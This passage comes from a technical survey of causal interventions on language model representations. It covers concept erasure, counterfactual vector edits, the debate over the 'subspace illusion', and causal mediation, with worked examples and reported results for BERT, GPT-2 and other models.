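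When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated nullspace projection, it did less damage than random deletion for two of the three properties. For syntactic relations, this is because the method applied 779 projections to vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves little of the vector whichever directions one picks. Mean projection needed only 41. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property did more damage than random deletion in all three cases, which supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties to predict words. But the effect was much smaller with LEACE, where erasing syntactic relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

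BERT relies on part-of-speech information more for some word classes than for others. When LEACE erased coarse parts of speech, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21%, while its accuracy on verbs stayed at 42%.

Both controls leave some room for doubt. Deleting 41 random directions out of 768 hardly changes anything, so a targeted edit can easily have a larger effect. This control matches the number of directions deleted but not how far the vectors move, and class means may well differ along directions in which the vectors vary a lot for other reasons. The other control gives back the correct labels, which raised accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE. But it retrains the prediction layer, which may learn to rely on the labels whether or not the original layer did. Neither control can separate a property from a close correlate that shares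 its directions.

A change in a model's output is harder to explain away when researchers predict its direction beforehand. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the gap as part of the clause, BERT should become more likely to predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

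Their method, AlterRep, works in three steps:

1. Nullspace projection finds eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them.
2. To encode "inside", the method flips the vector's component along each direction that has the wrong sign, then multiplies all eight components by four.
3. The edited vector replaces the original one at the masked verb in a single layer, and the remaining layers run as usual.

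In our example, flipping the sign of the $u$-coordinate of $2u + v$ and multiplying it by four gives $-8u + v$, a value that real text may never produce. Ravfogel and colleagues report similar trends for other multipliers.

They tried to exclude correlates. The training sentences included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the same word occurred both inside and outside a relative clause. All verbs were in the past tense so that the directions would not encode overt marks of singular and plural.

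Before the edit, BERT gave the wrong verb form an average probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Encoding "inside" at layer 7 of 12 raised this by 14 percentage points. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, but BERT had little room to improve. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, it lowered the probability by up to 16 points. In sentences where the edits should have no effect grammatically, such as "The officer ___ nice", they made no significant difference, and edits using ten random subspaces did not reproduce the pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

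Probes could find the clause boundaries in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the information only in those layers. Another possible explanation for the early layers is that later attention restores what the edit changed. They advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones, because the edit uses linear directions in a nonlinear network.

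Since then, researchers have moved from one grammatical feature in BERT to single words in larger models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August, start from a hypothesis about how a vector might encode which word stands where. Each word, or "filler", has a vector $f_i$, and each position, or "role", has a vector $r_i$. The tensor product $f_i \otimes r_i$, a table of all products of their entries, encodes the pair. The full representation is then

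$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

They fit $W$, $b$ and the filler and role vectors to a network's actual representations. If the fit is good, one can replace a single word by subtracting one term and adding another. With $T(\cdot)$ for the fitted term of a pair, turning the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U takes the edit

$$h' = h - T(\text{third}: \text{Z}) + T(\text{third}: \text{U}).$$

McCoy and colleagues tested such edits in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three ways of transforming English sentences. In one case the input was "-2 + 3 * -4". They edited the vectors to replace 3 with 8, and counted a success if the model answered −34 instead of −14. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

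Edits that replace a word are perhaps less surprising, because they change the vectors at that word's position throughout the network, which is close to changing the input. Edits that change a word's role are more informative. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers left "polite" in place and changed its role from describing the object to describing the subject. GPT-OSS then transformed the sentence as if the economists had been polite. Such edits succeeded 98.0% of the time for adjectives. When the researchers edited only the vectors at the word itself, replacing words still worked almost as well, but changing roles worked much worse, so information about structure seems to be spread over the vectors of many words.

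These results are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses the encoding, because the model itself produced the answers. The same paper also reports edits to the vectors at full stops in seven language models, where a separately trained decoder reconstructed the sentence from the edited vector. Those edits show that the vector contains the sentence in an orderly form, but not that the language model uses it. Each GPT-OSS edit changes vectors at many positions and layers together, so the results do not show where the model uses the encoding or which of the replaced mechanisms matter.

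Premise 3 is also easier to satisfy here than for gender. The researchers generated their sentences from templates, so "polite" could describe the subject as easily as the object. In real biographies, gender correlates with profession, names and many other things, so the same evidence is harder to get.

### Three effects under one name

Even if the first four premises hold, "the concept's effect" could mean the effect of the vector, of the encoding, or of the concept itself, as it appears in the text or in the world. To show how these effects differ, we return to the vector $h = 2u + v$ and the second text at $s = -u + 3v$. Let the network's score for "nurse" be twice the $v$-coordinate minus the $u$-coordinate, so the score for $h$ is 0.

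| What changes | New vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector, replaced by $s$ | $-u + 3v$ | 7 |
| The encoding of gender, swapped with that of $s$ | $-u + v$ | 3 |
| The text, rewritten to describe a woman | $-u + 1.5v$ | 4 |

In the last row, we assume that rewriting the text also moves the $v$-coordinate a little, perhaps because the new first name has other associations. Each of the three numbers is the correct answer to a different question. Surgery that satisfies premises 3 and 4 gives the middle number.

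Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, argue that their edit also gives the effect of the concept. They split the vector into a part $X^\parallel$, which covaries with gender, and a remainder $X^\perp$, which doesn't. The edit keeps $X^\perp$ and replaces $X^\parallel$ with the value a linear regression predicts from $X^\perp$ for texts about the other gender. They show that the edited vector is the expected value of the counterfactual in a causal model where gender affects $X^\parallel$ but not $X^\perp$.

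The derivation is sound, and it makes the causal language exact. But it assumes, without showing, that the causal model has no arrow from gender to $X^\perp$. The projection only ensures that the two are uncorrelated, so if gender influences $X^\perp$ in a non-linear way, the edit misses that influence.

Lemberger and Saillenfest also compared the edit with rewritten texts. They used template sentences about people's moods, extending a dataset by Feder and colleagues in which "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". A classifier predicted one of five moods from BERT's vectors. The table gives the average change in its predicted probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. In the biased training data, 80% of the joyful sentences and 20% of the others were about women (or, for race, about African Americans).

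| Concept and training data | Rewriting the text | Editing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, biased | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, biased | 0.192 | 0.211 |

After balanced training, the gender directions did not help the classifier predict mood, and editing them barely changed its predictions. Rewriting the text changed the predictions twelve times as much. Most of that change must come from parts of the vector that the edit does not alter, and some of it probably has little to do with gender, since a rewritten sentence contains a different name. After biased training, the average effects of the two changes were closer, but the edited vector and the rewritten text led to the same predicted mood in only 72% of cases.

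Feder and colleagues made a similar comparison, measuring the effect by the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With balanced data, rewriting the gender in the text changed the predictions by 0.086, while CausaLM estimated 0.125 and nullspace projection 0.313. For race, the three figures were 0.014, 0.046 and 0.591. Feder and colleagues suggest that nullspace projection overestimates the effect because it does not protect correlated concepts, which would violate premise 4. CausaLM comes much closer but estimates a slightly different effect, because rewriting changes a man to a woman, whereas CausaLM removes gender information from the network's representations.

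Mood templates are artificial. To get more natural texts, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them to change one aspect, either the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people then rated each text overall from one to five stars.

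The benchmark makes it possible to compare the different effects. The next table shows how much the star rating rises when one aspect goes from negative to positive. The first column of numbers comes from Abraham and colleagues, and the other two from Lemberger and Saillenfest, who trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to predict the rating.

| Aspect | People's rating, text rewritten | Classifier's rating, text rewritten | Classifier's rating, vector edited |
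|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

For food, the classifier responds to a rewritten review much as people do, but it gives service more weight than people do. The vector edit overstates the classifier's own response to service by about half. Lemberger and Saillenfest consider the last two columns well aligned, and the signs and the order of the aspects do agree. However, someone who relied on the edit would conclude that service affects the classifier almost as much as food does. The overstatement may arise because diners who like the service tend to like the food too, so the directions for service also carry some of the praise for the food.

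Even the people's ratings do not show what good food does to a diner. They show how readers respond to a text in which a paid writer has imagined better food. *CEBaB* defines the ideal comparison as one in which the concept changes and the rest of the diner's situation, $u$, stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{N}(\phi(x)) \mid do(C = c', U = u)\big] - \mathcal{N}\big(\phi(x_u^{C=c})\big),$$

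where $\phi$ turns a text into a vector and $\mathcal{N}$ is the classifier. The rewritten reviews only approximate this, and *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) accordingly calls them "approximate counterfactuals". A diner who had really eaten a terrible lobster might not have mentioned the decor at all.

Averages also hide errors about individual reviews. Abraham and colleagues measured how far each method's predicted change in the classifier's output was from the actual change after rewriting. None of the six methods they tested, which included CausaLM and nullspace projection, clearly beat a simple baseline that uses the classifier's output for a different diner's review with the desired labels. Lemberger and Saillenfest's edit later beat this baseline at predicting the size of the change, but not its direction. The edit's direction error was 0.86 or 0.87,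 depending on how they treated reviews that don't mention the aspect, compared with 0.83 for the baseline and 1.00 for random guesses.

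## Whether the rest of the representation is really held fixed

Premise 4 is that the rest of the representation stays as it was. Editing the vector at one position in layer 5 doesn't change anything the network computed before that point, or the vectors at the other positions in that layer. So "the rest" here means the part of the edited vector that doesn't encode the concept. If the columns of $U$ span the concept subspace, this part is $(I - UU^\top)h$, which is $v$ when $h = 2u + v$.

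The rest of the representation means the rest of the edited vector. Later layers must still be computed from that vector as usual, because holding them fixed too would keep the edit from affecting the output. So if editing gender at layer 5 changes how layer 9 encodes the person's profession, that change may be part of gender's effect. But a change in how the layer 5 vector itself encodes profession cannot be part of that effect, because the coordinates of one vector don't influence each other. The network computes them together from the layer below, so the change must come from the edit.

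Projecting and swapping leave $(I - UU^\top)h$ unchanged by construction. This guarantees that the coordinates outside the subspace stay fixed, but premise 4 requires that everything else the vector encodes stay fixed.

### Concepts that share directions

Take $h = (2, 1)$ again, with gender along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the network reads a second concept, say formality, from the first neuron alone, so formality is 2. Erasing gender by plain projection gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which lowers formality to 0.8. The $v$-coordinate is still 1, but the network doesn't read formality from $v$.

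If the network reads a concept with the direction $w$, erasing along $u$ changes that reading by $-(u^\top h)(u^\top w)$, which here is $-2 \cdot 0.6 = -1.2$. When $h$ has a nonzero component along $u$, the change is zero only if $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular.

Plain projection is orthogonal, which means that it moves the vector along the same direction it uses to measure gender. An oblique projection measures with $u$ but moves along some other direction $d$:

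$$h' = h - \frac{u^\top h}{u^\top d}\, d .$$

To spare formality we can choose $d = (0, 1)$, which leaves the first neuron alone.

| | Vector | Gender | Formality | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | $(2, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Orthogonal projection | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Oblique projection | $(2, -1.5)$ | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

LEACE is usually an oblique projection too, but its directions are chosen to keep the edit small, and it has no list of concepts to protect.

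Protecting formality makes the edit larger, and its size rises steeply as the angle between the two directions shrinks. If the angle were 10 degrees, erasing gender without changing formality would move $h$ by about 11.5. The researcher also has to know which concepts to protect. Networks seem to encode more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be perpendicular.

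Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes its target and also, by a separate route, something else that affects the outcome. For example, a pill might lower cholesterol and, independently, blood pressure. If patients who take it have fewer heart attacks, we can't conclude that lower cholesterol is the reason. Using the pill to intervene on cholesterol violates Woodward's condition that every path from the intervention to the effect goes through the target. If the pill lowered blood pressure only by lowering cholesterol, it would not be fat-handed. In our example, orthogonal projection is a fat-handed intervention on gender whenever formality affects the output. The oblique projection avoids that problem, but it would be fat-handed if the network read a third concept from the second neuron.

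Side effects of this kind seem to be common. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports tests on a dataset in which every text has labels for several concepts. The features that current methods find mostly correlate with one concept each. Yet steering the top feature for one concept often significantly affected many others, including unrelated ones. These effects appeared downstream of the edit, so the edit may have moved several encodings at once, or it may have moved only one and later layers spread the change to other concepts. Only the first would make the edit fat-handed, but either would frustrate an attempt to change a single property of the text.

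### Concepts that occur together in the data

Two concepts can have perpendicular directions in the network and still be correlated in the texts researchers use to estimate those directions. Suppose the first coordinate of a representation is gender and the second is formality. If male texts average $(1, 0.5)$ and female texts $(-1, -0.5)$, the difference between the means is $(-2, -1)$, which is about 27 degrees away from the gender axis. Adding this vector to the representation of a male text changes its gender to female but also lowers its formality by 1.

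*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept but aren't necessary for it. It compared the directions these classifiers learned with deliberately misaligned ones, trained to detect the accompanying features.

Correlation also makes it hard to tell whether an edit has worked. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, and one axis of its vectors encodes number while the other encodes the verb. Erasing the number axis is the correct edit, but the verb axis still reveals the number, because "walk" is always plural.

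Before we see the vector, the uncertainty about number is 0.88 bits, and either axis alone removes all of it. Adding the information from the two axes therefore gives 1.76 bits, twice as much as there is. If we require the rest of the vector to contain no information about number, the correct erasure fails, and only the projection that deletes everything passes.

Guerner and colleagues solve this by breaking the correlation. They take the concept part $h_\parallel$ from one text and the remainder $h_\perp$ from another, independently, so that

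$$q(h_\parallel, h_\perp) = p(h_\parallel)\, p(h_\perp).$$

They then add the two parts, run the model's output layer on the sum, and look at which words become likely. Adding the remainder of a "walk" text to a singular concept part should give "walks", a word this model never produces on its own.

| Probability of | walk | walks | go | goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own text | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
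| After recombining the parts | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

In the second row, "walk" and "walks" occur in the same ratio as "go" and "goes", so the verb carries 0 bits about number and the number axis carries all 0.88 bits. The method resembles a randomised trial, which makes treatment independent of stone size. It also needs no probe, because the words the model outputs show what each part contributes.

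On this basis, Guerner and colleagues define four scores, each ideally 1. *Erasure* is high if the remainder contains little information about the concept, and *encapsulation* is high if the concept subspace contains most of that information. *Containment* is high if the subspace contains little other information about the next word, and *stability* is high if the remainder keeps that other information. They scored the one-dimensional subspaces that LEACE finds for the grammatical number of English verbs, the grammatical gender of French adjectives, and the sentiment of restaurant reviews about food, service, ambiance and noise.

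| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average of all tests | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

(Scores can exceed 1 because they compare recombined vectors with the originals.)

Containment is the most informative measure for premise 4. On average, the single direction that LEACE assigned to a concept also contained 23% of the model's other information about the next word, so editing along this direction changes more than the concept. Such edits still controlled verb number well. With only this part of the vector replaced, both models gave the verb form of the requested number a higher probability than the alternative almost as often as they had originally done so for the correct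 form. For French gender, the same procedure did worse than erasure.

### Scoring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the side effects that several types of surgery have on the edited vector itself. They gave BERT sentences from Wikipedia like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The surgery was meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", which should not affect the verb.

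They edited the vector at the gap and read both properties from the result with *validation probes*. These are classifiers trained on different sentences from the ones used to design the edit, and on a sample in which the two numbers were independent. With $\delta$ for the distance between two probability distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences),

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{goal}}), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}.$$

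Completeness is about the edit's effect on the target property, while selectivity is about its effect on the other property. The number $m$ is the largest possible distance from the original distribution. When the edit is an erasure, the goal is an even split between the target property's values, and the researchers rescale completeness to run from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose we edit the vector to make "boy" plural, and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the edit also lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.95 to 0.65, selectivity is $1 - 0.30/0.95$, or 0.68. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability, which here is 0.78. Reliability is low if either score is low. Leaving the vector unedited gives a selectivity of 1, but if the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.02, completeness is 0.02 and reliability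 is only 0.04.

They compared two linear erasers (one of them iterative nullspace projection), AlterRep, and three nonlinear methods that shift a vector until a small neural network changes its prediction. Every method had a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. The nonlinear methods were more reliable in early and middle layers, while the linear methods were more reliable in later layers. Methods that switch the concept to another value were far more reliable than erasers throughout.

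The more reliable edits also changed BERT's answers more. This is evidence against the concern in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that more powerful edits may do more collateral damage, making it impossible to tell whether the damage or the target property changed the behaviour. But the evidence covers only one property the edits were meant to preserve. An edit could leave "keys" plural and ruin the encoding of tense without changing the reliability score.

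I would also hesitate to treat the low scores for erasure as a fact about erasure alone.

An erasure counts as complete only if the probe gives both values the same probability. A probe trained on natural vectors may give unequal probabilities for a vector halfway between the classes, just as the decoder in Avitan and colleagues' experiment wrote "he" for most of the erased biographies. The nonlinear methods may instead have an advantage, because they work like adversarial attacks, which make small changes that cause a classifier to err, and a change that works on one probe may work on another.

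### Vectors that no text produces

Guerner and colleagues avoid double counting by pairing parts that never occur together, but training never shaped how the network behaves on the recombined vectors. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such vectors divergent representations and shows that they are hard to avoid.

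Combining coordinates from natural vectors can produce a vector outside the natural set. Suppose that all natural vectors of a class lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lie in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes along which we swap.

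Grant and colleagues also compared natural with edited vectors for three common methods: adding a difference between means, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a learned subspace. They measured the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a baseline that compared natural vectors with each other, even where the edits changed behaviour as intended.

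Some divergence is harmless. If the next weight matrix maps a change to zero, the change cannot affect anything computed from that matrix's output. Later layers may also depend only on the sign of a coordinate, so that 0.5 and 3 have the same effect, even if 3 never occurs together with the rest of the vector. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter a layer in between, so whether it is harmless depends on whether the claim is about the output or that layer.

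To show how divergence can mislead, Grant and colleagues construct a small network. It takes a vector $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ and computes three hidden units,

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5),\\
a_2 &= \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5),\\
a_3 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

The network assigns the input to class A if their sum is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural vectors. The edit adds the difference between the class means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each class B vector.

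| Input | Vector | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

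The edit succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only through $a_3$, a unit that is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude in both cases that the edit had activated the mechanism the network uses to recognise class A, which is false in the first case.

A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours C when high. When this value is low, the network still assigns the edited first case to A. When it is between 0.75 and 1, the network assigns that case to C, although it would assign no natural vector to C at those values. Testing only at low values would not reveal this, and nobody can test every context.

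To remedy this, they train the edit with a penalty on each edited vector's distance from an average of natural vectors that have the intended concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to the natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. Edits trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

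The penalty reduces the risk but does not remove it, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. It does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and an average of natural vectors may not behave like a natural vector. In their example, the average of the two class-A vectors is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which makes all three hidden units zero, and the network assigns it to class B.

### The subspace illusion

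In the network above, an edit accidentally activated an inactive unit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that researchers may unknowingly select for such edits when they train a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as desired.

Their example has three neurons. For an input $x$, the hidden vector is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third passes the input through to the output.

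Now let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, and swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third neuron:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5, even though the third neuron still holds 1. The difference in the disconnected neuron has moved the dormant neuron away from 0, which has changed the output. Swapping either of these two neurons alone would not change it.

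In a transformer's MLP layers, many directions in the hidden space have no effect on later computation. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small, for example, has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix then reduces their activations to 768 numbers. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore don't affect the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". They trained two directions to encode which name came first, one in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. The middle column shows the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100% the preference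 is gone, and a negative figure means it grew.

| What the researchers swapped | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, whole vector | −8% | 0% |
| MLP neurons, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction among the 3,072 neurons moved the answer towards the wrong name, although swapping all of the neurons did not. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero, even though that part has no effect by itself. They conclude that swapping this direction creates a pathway instead of revealing an existing one. However, based on further experiments, they regard the direction in the residual stream as faithful to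 the model's computation.

### The reply, and what survives

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the effects it describes as facts about how networks distribute information, and think a clear case would be evidence of latent causal structure. The vectors that a network computes can have components in directions that its next matrix maps to zero.

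Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the obviously correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Its connected part, which is parallel to the output weights, is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that swapping along the whole direction gives 5, but swapping along the connected part gives 1.8.

This calculation depends on a choice of scale. The swap formula assumes a vector of length 1, but $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. If we rescale it, the hidden vector becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make matters worse, which is wrong for this example. But the illusory direction passes too, because after rescaling the two directions have the same connected part. The test therefore cannot separate them in this small network. Makelov and colleagues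 note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, where the connected space has hundreds of dimensions, the two directions did give different results on the test.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Log-odds can exaggerate small changes, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one can matter without flipping the answer alone. In a factual recall experiment, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need not encode anything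 beyond "return the other answer". Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, later became a co-author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the underlying question on a much larger scale, with 90 tasks and fourteen open models of up to 32 billion parameters, none newer than 2025. They compared each learned direction with swapping the whole vector at the same place. Swapping the whole vector involves no training, so it shows how much of the effect the network itself transmits through that place.

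To a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output the opposite way. In the three-neuron network, swapping the whole vector raises the output from 1 to 5, but swapping only along the direction with the largest effect, about $(0.44, 0.55, 0.71)$, raises it to 9.3. Training that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions.

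In real models, swapping part of a vector can have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions by distributed alignment search, a method for learning which part of a vector to swap. Its usual objective is to make the source input's answer as probable as possible. At the last vector before the output, the median effect of swapping along these directions was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of swapping the whole vector, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of swapping the whole vector, the median deviation from that effect was 3%. Inside six small models, directions trained with the usual objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

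At 4,300 of these places, changing the learned direction moved the output, although changing the whole vector, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, did not significantly move it the same way. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Freezing the later attention patterns removed about three quarters of their sum. Many of these directions seem to work by making later positions attend to a place that would otherwise get little attention.

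These results answer the objection about training on single examples, because the directions came from many examples. On held-out sentence templates for the task with two names, they still had a larger effect than the whole vector in all 13 cases. The results don't settle whether "illusion" is the right word. The edited network does produce the larger effect, so in that sense Wu and colleagues are right that the researchers have discovered something about it. But premise 4 is part of an argument about what a concept does in the network as it normally runs, so an effect that the whole vector does not transmit is the wrong one to measure.

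Comparing the size of a direction's effect with that of the whole vector is not a complete check either. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole vector, and in GPT-2 the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only swaps, so their figures don't carry over directly to erasure or steering. Inside the small models, swaps along the difference between class means, which is computed without training, usually had effects close to that of the whole vector. The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output and then cite that change as evidence for the direction.

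## Causal mediation: effects that pass through a representation

In the two-dimensional example, rewriting the text to describe a woman raised the score for "nurse" by 4, and changing only the encoding of gender raised it by 3. If we rewrite the text but hold the $u$-coordinate at its old value, the vector becomes $2u + 1.5v$, and the score, which is twice the $v$-coordinate minus the $u$-coordinate, rises from 0 to 1.

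In causal mediation theory, a mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Here the encoding of gender is a mediator between the text and the score. The text has an indirect effect of 3 through the encoding and a direct effect of 1 that bypasses it, for a total effect of 4.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $X$ be a cause, $Z$ a mediator and $Y$ an outcome, and let $X$ change from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$. Write $Y_x$ and $Z_x$ for the values that $Y$ and $Z$ take under $do(X = x)$. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines:

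$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}],\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second line, $X$ changes but $Z$ keeps the value it had before the change. In the third line, $X$ stays the same but $Z$ takes the value it would have had if $X$ had changed.

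Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, who then take aspirin for them. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's direct effect is the change in recovery if every patient took the drug but only the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. Its indirect effect is the change in recovery if no patient took the drug but each took the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

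The *controlled* direct effect instead fixes aspirin at the same dose for everyone. It can differ from the natural direct effect. For example, if a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not. A controlled indirect effect doesn't exist, because no dose of aspirin would stop the drug from acting directly.

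Robins and Greenland studied the same problem in epidemiology before Pearl's paper, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl adopted their definition of the "pure" direct effect and renamed it "natural".

### When the parts do not add up

In the "nurse" example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the score is linear. Now suppose that $Z = X$ and $Y = X + Z + 2XZ$, and that $X$ changes from 0 to 1. The table gives $Y$ for each combination of $X$ and $Z$.

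| | $Z$ as it is when $X = 0$ | $Z$ as it is when $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 4 |

The total effect is 4, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 1. The remaining 2 comes from the term $2XZ$, which is nonzero only when $X$ and $Z$ are both 1.

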